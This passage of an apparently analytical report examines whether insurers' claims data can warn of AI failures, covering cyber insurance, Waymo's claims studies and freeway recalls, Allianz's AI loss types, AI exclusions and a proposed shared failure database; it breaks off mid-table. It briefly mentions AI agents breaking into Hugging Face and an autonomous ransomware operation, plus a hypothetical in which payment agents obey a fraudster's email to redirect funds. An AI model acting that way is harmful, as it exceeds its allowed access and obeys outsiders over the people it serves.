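4. They need to know which safeguards work. Their own claims files often could not tell them, partly because of the lawyers.
5. One attack on a widely used product could hit many customers at once, so insurers limited how much coverage they sold.
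6. AI has the same problems, and some are worse. The technology changes quickly, it is harder to inspect, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved.

They conclude that insurers will help AI companies limit their legal costs without making their products much safer, so regulators should require incident reports, tests and audits. They make an exception for visible, frequent harms such as driverless car crashes, for which insurers may be able to collect good data.

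The evidence from cyber insurance supports the steps about data and safeguards well. The step about pricing matters less for early warning, because an insurer that charges every retailer of the same size the same premium can still notice an unusual group of claims. A shared product that causes many losses at once is bad for an insurer's finances but produces a clearer signal.

Regulators might not get much better information simply by asking for it. The regulators interviewed had often failed to obtain forensic reports, and one had mostly stopped asking. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, including the weakness that attackers exploited and the defenses in place. As of October 2025 the requirement had not taken effect, and Schwarcz and Wolff expected it to in 2026. They believe such reporting could have started twenty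 years earlier if the government had not waited for insurers. But each company would still write its own report, and it might have few details to give if its lawyer had kept the investigators from writing down their findings.

For that reason, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods also propose a new confidentiality privilege for investigations of cyberattacks, which would apply whether or not a lawyer was in charge. A company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing the protection, so insurers could demand a report before paying. On its own, the privilege would make it harder for victims to prove that a company had been careless, so the researchers would also require companies to disclose more about serious attacks, and perhaps to preserve server logs and other raw evidence for anyone who sues. Their proposal seems better suited to the problem than a reporting requirement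 alone.

### Did insurers spread multi-factor authentication?

The main reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that cyber insurers did eventually improve security. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that insurers came to agree on requiring safeguards including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he did the research before joining it. Tech Policy Press likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

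Insurers have real power over security because companies that need coverage will often install what their insurer requires. But many insurers demanded multi-factor authentication too late to prevent the ransomware losses. Trout and colleagues argue that if insurers had faced pressure to set minimum standards earlier, it might have spread sooner and "blunted the ransomware surge". Insurers also didn't discover it by studying claims, because security experts already recommended it.

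It is also unclear how much the new requirements reduced losses. Insurers' results on standalone policies improved in 2021, but the average premium rose by 25%, according to Aon figures in *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops*. If claims had cost as much per policy as in 2020, that increase alone would have cut losses from 73 cents per dollar of premium to about 58.

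Later figures are mixed. The average ransom paid by the American clients of Aon, an insurance broker, fell by 77% in 2024, which NAIC attributes to better safeguards and negotiation. But cyber claims across the market rose by almost 40% that year, while the number of policies stayed flat. Losses reached 53 cents per dollar of premium in 2025, passing 50 cents for the first time since the ransomware surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Prices were falling, which would have raised that figure even if attacks had not become more costly.

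Multi-factor authentication is therefore good evidence that insurers can spread a known safeguard, but not that they can find a new danger in their claims. Trout accepts that lawyers have prevented people from learning from cyberattacks, and he too wants laws that require more disclosure.

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about AI, arguing that insurers should find it easier to share data on AI errors than on cyberattacks because a record of how often a model produces false information does not help hackers or expose anyone's personal information. But the lawyers in the interviews worried mainly about plaintiffs. If the bookkeeping firm's agent sends a client's money to the wrong companies, the firm's lawyer has the same reason as the furniture retailer's to discourage a written explanation. An insurer that wants one will probably have to require it in the policy.

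## Driverless cars: claims data on an AI system in use

Driverless taxis log their trips in detail, including the distance driven, so their operators have much of the information that cyber insurers lacked. Claims data therefore probably work better for driverless cars than for any other AI product. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, has published two studies of its liability claims with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Both found that its cars led to far fewer claims than human drivers do. But in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over a fault that had injured nobody and that claims data could hardly have revealed.

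### Claims per million miles

The two studies count liability claims for damage and injuries that other people blame on the car. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage. Swiss Re built the baseline for human drivers from claims against privately owned cars insured in the same zip codes. Staff of the two companies wrote the studies together and appear to have had no outside funder. Waymo benefits from a good result, and Swiss Re may hope to sell coverage for driverless cars.

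The first study, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, included 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, a rate based on only three claims. The property damage rate for human drivers was 3.26 per million miles.

The second study, published in December 2024, extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, according to Waymo (2024).

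| | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Expected from human drivers over the same distance | 78 | 26 |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.08 | 1.03 |
| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 78% to 95% | 72% to 99% |

The intervals in the last row were calculated from Waymo's counts using the standard method for rare events, treating the human rate as exact. They are wide, but even their lower ends would be a large improvement. The study also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models that had automatic braking and similar features, and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

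Both injury claims were still open when the study counted them. If the insurer eventually paid nothing on either, the study may have overstated Waymo's injuries. But claims from crashes near the end of the period could have arrived too late to count because of the reporting lag. Three more injury claims would have lowered the reduction from 92% to 81%.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points to another weakness, this one in the first study's baseline. Waymo knows its own mileage, but Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured people drove each year, and the estimate may be inaccurate. Even if people in the second study had driven 25% farther than estimated, the reduction in property damage claims would be 86% instead of 88%. They would have to have driven almost nine times as far as estimated to eliminate the reduction.

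No larger claims study seems to have appeared since Waymo and Swiss Re published their 2024 results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a June 2026 paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, still cites those results, although Waymo has now driven more than ten times the distance they covered. The car insurers' data pool at HLDI can't provide newer figures because it excludes vehicles insured for commercial use, so the public has to wait for Waymo and Swiss Re to publish again.

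### Crash reports and the comparison with people

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators, including Waymo, to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days and others monthly, according to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Less severe crashes of automated vehicles must be reported only if property damage exceeds a threshold.

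These reports arrive much sooner than most claims, but they are hard to compare with human driving. If a car bumps a Waymo at a red light, Waymo may have to report the crash, but two human drivers might just exchange phone numbers and leave. About half of all crashes never reach the police, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, so comparing Waymo's reports with police records would make Waymo look more dangerous than it is.

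Claims data measure human drivers and Waymo's cars the same way, by whether someone asked an insurer for money. They also partly reflect fault, since a driver who hits a stationary Waymo has little reason to claim against it. The comparison is imperfect, because two drivers can settle a scratched bumper in cash, which is difficult with an empty taxi, and people may be readier to claim against a large company than against another driver. Both differences would add to Waymo's claims, so its real advantage could be larger than the studies found. But driverless cars often travel empty, so some of the reduction in injury claims may reflect fewer people on board.

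For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the crash reports usable by reading each account and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes passed or might have passed that test. They counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving (Collision Repair Mag). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower.

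The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, on average.

This comparison left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. The researchers also warned that reading crash accounts by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). IIHS wants a national system that collects mileage along with crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that without such a system, researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that choose to publish their mileage. Only Waymo had published enough for the IIHS study.

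Waymo's latest analysis covers far more driving than any of these studies. Over 271 million miles through June 2026, the company calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Because Waymo chose the method and did the calculation itself, the smaller IIHS study is a useful check. The studies measure different things, so their percentages should differ somewhat, but all of them found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers.

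### Why a good record says little about causes

Crash reports show more clearly than insurance claims which types of crash Waymo avoids. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarizes an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles, which sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The claims data include only nine property damage claims, too few to learn much from sorting them the same way.

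If a Waymo hits a parked van, the claim file may show that Waymo is liable without showing whether the software failed to see the van, misjudged its width or swerved to avoid something else. Waymo's engineers can usually look for the cause in the car's log, but a count of claims doesn't include that information.

A safe product also produces very few claims to study. At Waymo's 2024 rate, ten million miles would bring three or four property damage claims. If a bad software update doubled the rate, the same distance would bring about seven. But even at the original rate, seven or more claims would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so an analyst could not be confident that the rate had changed.

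### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began months before California's ban. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on April 19. A company committee began reviewing these incidents the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge.

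The committee met again the day after the Bay Area incidents and restricted freeway driving a second time. On June 8 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognize construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

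The update did not solve the problem. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, although the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that event to November 5. Rivers also reports that a day after the closure incident, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A driver filmed it, and the video spread on social media.

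California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesman cited the danger to construction workers and noted that the latest incidents came after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents in May (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. It says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

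It is not clear who first told the DMV about the Burlingame closure. Highway patrol officers saw the other incident, and the DMV had been dealing with the problem since May. The state acted within two days of the three incidents on November 9, or within six days if the earlier date for Burlingame is right. The public learned about the October incidents more slowly. Waymo filed the recall that listed them on November 19, up to seven weeks after the first one.

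An insurer would probably have received no liability claims from the eleven incidents, because there was no damaged car or injured person to claim for. The earlier claims studies could not have given any warning either, because they covered driving on city streets. A company's excellent claims record in one setting is of little use to an insurer once the company sends the same cars into another.

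### What exposed the other faults

Waymo has recalled its software for several other faults since late 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describe the school bus and flood recalls, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the police signals recall.

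| Fault | First known event | What exposed it | First response | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car moves off while a school bus still has its stop arm out | September 22, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring; police citations followed | Software update from November 5 | Decided December 2 |
| Car slows for a flooded road but does not stop | April 20, 2026 | One incident with an empty car | Driving restrictions the same day | Decided April 24 |
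| Car enters a freeway construction zone | April 11, 2026 | Incidents reviewed by a Waymo committee | Freeway restrictions after the April incidents | Decided June 8 |
| Car drives in a closed freeway lane | October 2026 | Repeated incidents, some known to the state | California's ban on November 11 | Filed November 19 |
| Car stops obeying an officer's signals when something blocks its view | Before November 6, 2026 | A collision | Software update completed November 6 | Filed November 19 |

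Only the fault in the last row was discovered through a collision that could easily have led to a claim. Even then, the insurer might have recorded an ordinary crash at an intersection and left out the important detail, that something had briefly hidden the officer from the car.

The school bus fault is the best example of finding a new failure mode early. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on while children might still have been crossing.

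Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus on September 22. In October its engineers noticed that this was happening more often and traced the increase to its cause. Every affected car had new software by November 17, eight weeks after the first known case. The bookkeeping firm took about twice as long to notify its insurer. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there had been no collisions, and traffic fines would not appear among liability claims.

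This worked because Waymo could track how often near misses happened and examine the logs to see why the cars had moved. But the recall filings are Waymo's own accounts, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company missed earlier cases or could have acted sooner.

Finding the fault also did not guarantee a lasting repair. After many more violations, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the school bus update had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The freeway update had failed in a similar way, so a regulator or insurer cannot safely assume that a completed recall has fixed the problem.

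If Waymo and Swiss Re had published a claims study on the day of California's ban, it would very likely have shown that the cars were much safer overall than human drivers. Even if that finding were correct, the DMV could still have been right to keep the cars away from construction workers. Claims data can measure how much harm a deployed system causes, but insurers cannot use them to detect a new failure mode before it causes a loss. For that, an insurer would need the operator's counts of near misses and the right to ask for the logs behind them.

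## AI losses in insurers' records in 2026

Insurers of ordinary businesses seldom know whether AI contributed to a loss, whereas an insurer that covers Waymo knows that AI was driving the car in every claim. According to Allianz Commercial's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in commercial insurers' claims data. But businesses ranked AI second in Allianz's 2026 survey of their main risks, up from tenth the year before.

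Allianz attributes the mismatch between the two rankings mostly to insurers' records, although the rankings could differ even if the records were perfect, since people can worry about losses that have not happened yet. Insurers file many AI losses under cyber, crime, product liability, or directors' and officers' (D&O) liability, which covers executives when investors sue them. Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that employees may use public AI tools without permission and leave no record of it.

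Allianz sells coverage for these losses, so it gains when companies worry about AI. Its admission that AI barely appears in claims is easy to believe because it runs against that interest. Its statement that confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" is harder to assess, because the announcement gives neither a count of confirmed AI claims nor an estimate of how many are hidden.

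### Allianz's four types of AI loss

| Type | AI's part in the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system's mistake causes the harm | A driver assistance system allegedly fails to detect a vehicle in a truck's blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is a major factor, but the loss comes from a wider business or legal problem | Investors sue executives for exaggerating what the company's AI can do, known as "AI washing" |
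| AI-accelerated | Criminals use AI to make an attack or fraud more effective | A deepfake video call tricks an employee of the engineering firm Arup, which loses £20 million |
| AI-dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the loss longer or costlier | An outage cuts off the AI that a retailer uses to run its warehouses |

The retailer had a cyber-related outage on the platform where it used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. Its distribution centers switched to paper, and staff picked the wrong products. Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's center for AI claims, said that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did, but an insurer could easily have recorded only the outage.

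Direct losses are the most likely to reveal a new failure mode because they are the only type that requires an AI system to have made a mistake. An AI washing suit, for example, concerns what executives told investors, and the product may have worked as its engineers intended. An insurer that wants to know how much AI costs it should add up all four types, but an engineer looking for new failure modes would have to separate out the direct losses.

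Allianz is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros and says cases like the truck crash and the AI washing suits could cost the industry about $100 million in total.

### One fraud, three codes

Suppose three property managers use the same AI agent to pay contractors on behalf of building owners. A fraudster posing as a roofer emails each manager's agent and asks it to send future payments to a new bank account. The agents change the details without phoning the roofer to check, as a careful clerk would have done, and each manager sends $400,000 of an owner's money to the fraudster.

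The managers have different insurers and claim under different policies.

| Policy | Likely code | What an analyst might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Social engineering | An employee fell for a scam |
| Crime | Fraudulent instruction | A thief diverted a payment |
| Professional liability | Negligent service | The manager was careless with a client's money |

All three codes are defensible. The insurer Chubb tells its customers that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once, including these three. But none of the codes shows that the agent was involved, so each insurer records another payment fraud and has no reason to suspect a faulty product. A pool that received only the codes would have three seemingly unrelated claims, much as NHTSA had reports about one ignition switch filed under several different components.

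Adding an AI label would solve only part of the problem, because a loss can fit more than one category. Under Allianz's scheme, the fraud is a direct loss because the agent made a bad decision. It is also an AI-accelerated loss if the fraudster used AI to write the emails. Hinton gives a similar example from Allianz's report, in which a facial recognition tool violates someone's privacy and the claim could count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

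Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims, according to the same report. Allianz is developing a way to code them by cause of loss across every line of insurance. In September 2026 CyberCube (2026), which sells insurers analysis of cyber risk, announced six "families" of AI events, and it offers a tool that maps the events to types of coverage. In *Machine State of Mind*, CyberCube expects the exact coverage to vary by insurer, so each insurer has to fill in the details for its own policies.

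A claims manager could use such a map to decide where to search for AI losses. For the property managers' fraud, the manager might look in the crime and professional liability files as well as the cyber files. The map doesn't show how many losses the search would find, because it describes what policies might cover rather than what customers have claimed.

### Why Resilience found no AI-specific attacks

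Resilience, a cyber insurer, has published one of the few results from actual claims. None of its losses in the first half of 2026 came from an AI-specific attack, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). Such attacks include prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read), exploiting a model, and misusing an AI agent. Resilience's customers have average annual revenue of $2.04 billion.

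One possible reason is that these attacks were rare. The result is good evidence that they were not yet a major cause of loss for large insured companies, but it does not rule out a small number. If an insurer finds no cases among n claims, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For an insurer with 500 claims, that would be 0.6%, and a new kind of attack might well begin with a share that small.

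Claims might also have arrived too late to count. Delay is unlikely to explain a lack of AI-run ransomware, since victims usually learn quickly that their files are locked, but mistakes take longer to notice. At the bookkeeping firm's pace of fifteen weeks, anything that went wrong after mid-March would have missed the June 30 cutoff. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after the period had ended, so the result doesn't cover that attack. A later count would include it only if Hugging Face was a Resilience customer and made a claim.

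Missing labels for AI involvement are probably the largest problem. Resilience also discussed JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without a human operator, according to the security company Sysdig. A victim of such an attack would find locked files and a ransom demand, just as in an attack run by a person. Somebody would have to study the attack closely to tell the difference, and the victim's lawyer may discourage a written explanation.

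Resilience attributed 85.3% of its losses in the period to people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request. Some of those voices may have been AI imitations. Allianz would call such a fraud an AI-accelerated loss, while Resilience could record it as ordinary social engineering, so the two insurers' findings conflict less than they seem to. Hinton cites an FBI figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025, which shows that some harm of this kind is occurring.

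Resilience's percentages provide no evidence that AI made fraud more successful, though they don't rule it out. Social engineering rose from 17.7% of losses in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% in the same period of 2026. But losses that began with a vendor fell from 81.5% to 2.3%, because 2026 had no equivalent of the huge 2024 attacks on suppliers such as Change Healthcare. If vendor losses are excluded from both periods, social engineering's share fell from about 96% to 87%. (This assumes that Resilience's categories don't overlap, which seems right because the four shares for 2026 add up to 100%.)

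Claims for wrongful data collection rose from 7.3% of the total number of Resilience's claims to 16.7% in a year. The increase was easy to measure because the company had a category for them.

Finally, the search covered only attacks, and many AI failures have no attacker. The bookkeeping firm's loss would not have counted as an AI-specific attack even if a Resilience policy had paid for it.

Resilience, like Allianz, sells cyber coverage and so has little commercial reason to understate the threat. This makes its finding of no losses from AI-run attacks more persuasive than its warning that their absence from its claims "won't last".

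### What lawsuits add to the picture

Lawsuits can be an early sign of what liability insurers will have to pay. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Allianz Commercial. Artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers by mid-2026, Hinton reports.

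Broader counts of AI lawsuits differ. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo that found more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025. CSIS cites another estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits related to AI in 2025 alone. In Gallagher Re's count, copyright infringement accounted for 11.2% of cases, slightly behind patents at 11.9%, but J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) ranks copyright cases first. The researchers presumably used different definitions of an AI lawsuit, so combining their totals or comparing one team's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure could be misleading.

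Growth rates can also sound more alarming than the underlying numbers. Gallagher Re's study found that lawsuits grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. If the total reached about 700, it would have started at only about 65. Testudo, which supplied the litigation data, is also one of the new specialist AI insurers.

In October 2026, Sellers described a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Deepfakes and copyright were prominent. Companies that use AI products without developing them, which insurers call deployers, barely appeared.

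This gap matters because most businesses that buy insurance are deployers, like the bookkeeping firm and the property managers. Deployers may have had few serious losses, or their disputes may seldom become public. These explanations are hard to tell apart if the study relies on public incidents and lawsuits. Insurers' files could help because they include disputes settled before anyone sued.

Copyright suits also reveal little about how AI fails. They usually allege that a developer trained a model on someone's work without permission, which the developer did on purpose. These suits and AI washing cases could make up a large part of insurers' early AI losses even if no AI system malfunctioned.

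Lawyers' own liability insurance is a more promising source of data on AI harms. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters see AI claims beginning to appear and losses rising. Courts have penalized law firms for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented, and the judge in such a case states the cause in a public order. Unlike the bookkeeping firm's insurer, an insurer that later receives a claim from the law firm's client can use that order as good evidence that AI was involved.

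### Losses that never become claims

Better codes would not help with losses that insurers never hear about, including some that nobody notices. Trout and colleagues point out that an AI agent often does not crash when it fails, and may appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. If the bookkeeping firm's agent had overpaid each supplier by $5, the client might never have called.

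Other losses are too small to appear in insurers' records. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. CSIS puts the cost at 812 Canadian dollars, which is surely below any retention a large airline would have. The case became famous because the customer took it to a tribunal.

Small losses from a repeated chatbot mistake can still exceed a policy's retention if the policy counts them together. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises 200 customers an $800 refund each, and the company has a retention of $50,000. If the policy treats the $160,000 in refunds as one event, the insurer pays $110,000 and has a record of the failure. If it treats them as 200 events, each falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. The policy's aggregation clause defines when related losses count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers writing AI coverage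 specify what makes losses related. One test might be whether the losses involve the same model, though this could expose an insurer to an enormous combined loss.

AI developers bear some of the largest losses themselves. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). CSIS says the company is paying from its own funds. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, far less than the multibillion-dollar claims against it. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The developer would control a captive's claims records.

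Contracts between developers and their customers probably make the data less useful for early warning than the missing records of huge lawsuits do, since those lawsuits are public anyway. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, except for some intellectual property claims. Other developers offer similar terms. If a company pays $20,000 a year for a model and loses $500,000 because of the model's mistake, it can recover at most $20,000 from the developer.

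Insurers that pay such a loss will usually face the same limit if they try to recover their money. State Farm's staff watched for faulty tires because the company could make the manufacturer reimburse it. The property managers' insurers would gain much less by proving that a model was at fault, so they might not pay to investigate.

Some harms never reach an insurer because nobody is in a position to sue. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with American federal court opinions. Disinformation, surveillance and other large-scale influence made up 8.5% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. If a million people each read a slightly misleading story, few could show a loss worth suing over, and a liability insurer would have nothing to pay.

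Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 14.9% of incidents, but the closest category made up only 4.7% of court opinions. Job applicants rejected by a biased hiring program may never learn that a program made the decision.

The study probably exaggerates the gap in places. Failures and limitations of AI systems, which made up 26.4% of incidents, also had no clear counterpart in court. But a judge would probably treat such a case as negligence or breach of contract, just as an insurer might. Many lawsuits also settle before a judge writes an opinion, and others go to state courts. The bookkeeping firm's dispute would be missing from the court opinions even though its insurer paid $140,000.

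### Silent coverage

Most policies that might pay for an AI agent's mistakes do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent coverage" accounted for over 90% of the AI agent risk that insurers carried in March 2026, mainly in cyber, directors and officers, general liability and technology policies. This figure can only be rough. They also quote the view that insurers probably don't know how much AI risk they carry because they are not asking customers about it. Trout's employer sells explicit AI coverage and would benefit if businesses distrusted their existing policies.

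The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, had to survey its members' opinions in mid-2025 because the market lacked underwriting and claims data on AI. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI when selling policies. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had mature rules for autonomous agents. The questions differed, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

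Silent coverage is better for a claims database than no coverage, because the policyholder still has a reason to report the loss. But nobody handling the claim needs to ask whether an employee or an AI agent made the mistake.

### How exclusions remove the data

Insurers are preparing to exclude some of these losses. According to CSIS, the news site The Information found in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

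The most common template comes from ISO, the Verisk company that also grades towns on fire protection. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions for general liability insurance:

- One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if generative AI caused it.
- A narrower one excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
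- Another excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

None of these exclusions would affect the bookkeeping firm, because its client's loss falls under a professional liability policy, but broader wording could. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, warns that an insurer could use a broad exclusion to deny a claim in which an AI tool played some part but human error was the main cause.

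*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that generative AI exclusions appeared in 2,369 records across 49 states by the middle of 2026. An insurer can have approval for an exclusion without using it. AIG obtained permission but says it has no current plans to apply its version. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that filing an exclusion and implementing it are different steps. How many businesses have lost coverage will be clear only after a round of renewals.

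In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found some losses explicitly covered, some in silent coverage and others excluded. CSIS reproduces a coarser analysis of 14 AI risks across eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are "excluded". This seems to contradict the estimate that most AI agent risk is in silent coverage, but the table gives every combination equal weight, however much money is at stake. It probably also counts losses that a policy was never meant to cover, such as stolen funds under a policy for injuries.

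AI exclusions can make claims fall even as losses rise. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, and in one year 5 in every 1,000 have an AI loss large enough to claim for, producing 50 claims. The next year the rate doubles, so 100 customers have such losses, but the insurer has added an AI exclusion to 6,000 of the policies. The 4,000 customers still covered make 40 claims, a fifth fewer than the year before.

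An analyst can correct for this by dividing the 40 claims by the 4,000 policies that still cover AI, which gives a rate of 10 per 1,000. That requires a record of which policies have the exclusion and what it excludes. The correction also assumes that customers with and without the exclusion are alike. If the insurer applied the exclusion first to the heaviest users of AI, the corrected rate would understate the problem.

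Exclusions may also make the claims that insurers do receive less accurate. A policyholder who expects a denial has a reason to blame an employee and leave out the AI agent. Someone suing the policyholder may do the same, because the insurer might not pay if the suit alleges that AI caused the loss. Berkley's wording makes this more likely, since an allegation is enough to trigger the exclusion.

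AI exclusions could also improve insurers' records, because they give insurers a financial reason to find out whether AI caused a loss, which insurers lack under silent coverage. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer cannot enforce an exclusion for failures of a developer's model unless logs allow someone to trace the error to the model. The file on a denied claim could therefore contain better evidence about the AI than the file on a paid one. For that evidence to serve as a warning, insurers would have to keep the files and include them in pooled data, and policyholders would have to keep filing claims they expected to be denied.

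### What new AI policies could record

Policies that explicitly cover AI could restore some of the missing data. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its product lines, according to CSIS. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI.

Such policies can improve the records because a customer no longer has to hide the AI to get paid, and may have to show that AI caused the loss. The insurer can then code the claim as an AI loss from the start. Applications and evaluations can also identify customers who use a product without trouble, which gives an analyst the exposure data needed to calculate a loss rate. Munich Re's mortgage policy is especially suitable because the insurer knows exactly which tool it covers. CFC may reach more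 ordinary businesses because it adds AI coverage to insurance they already buy.

For now, these policies cover a small and unusual part of the market. CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Kenneally described the standalone products as usually narrow, with limits that can be low relative to the risk. Companies that let an insurer test their AI are probably more careful than average, so their claims could make AI look safer than it is. Customers who buy coverage because they have had trouble with AI would bias the data the other way.

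The data will also belong to the few insurers that sell the policies. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that in new lines of business, insurers have usually refused to share data that might give them a pricing advantage.

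## Proposals to pool AI claims, and how fast a pool could detect a failure

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues published the most detailed plan for overcoming that reluctance. They ask insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database of AI failures now, while the market is young. The 37 authors include staff of two insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily agree with every claim. Four of them, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. A new insurer with few claims of its own would probably gain more from shared data than a large one.

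### What the shared database would contain

The database would combine insurers' claims, policyholders' records and public reports. A policyholder may have detailed logs of its own failures but knows little about anyone else's. Public reports cover many companies in less detail, and claims add disputes that companies settled privately.

Each entry would have a short summary and a set of standard fields. The bookkeeping firm's loss might look like this:

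| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
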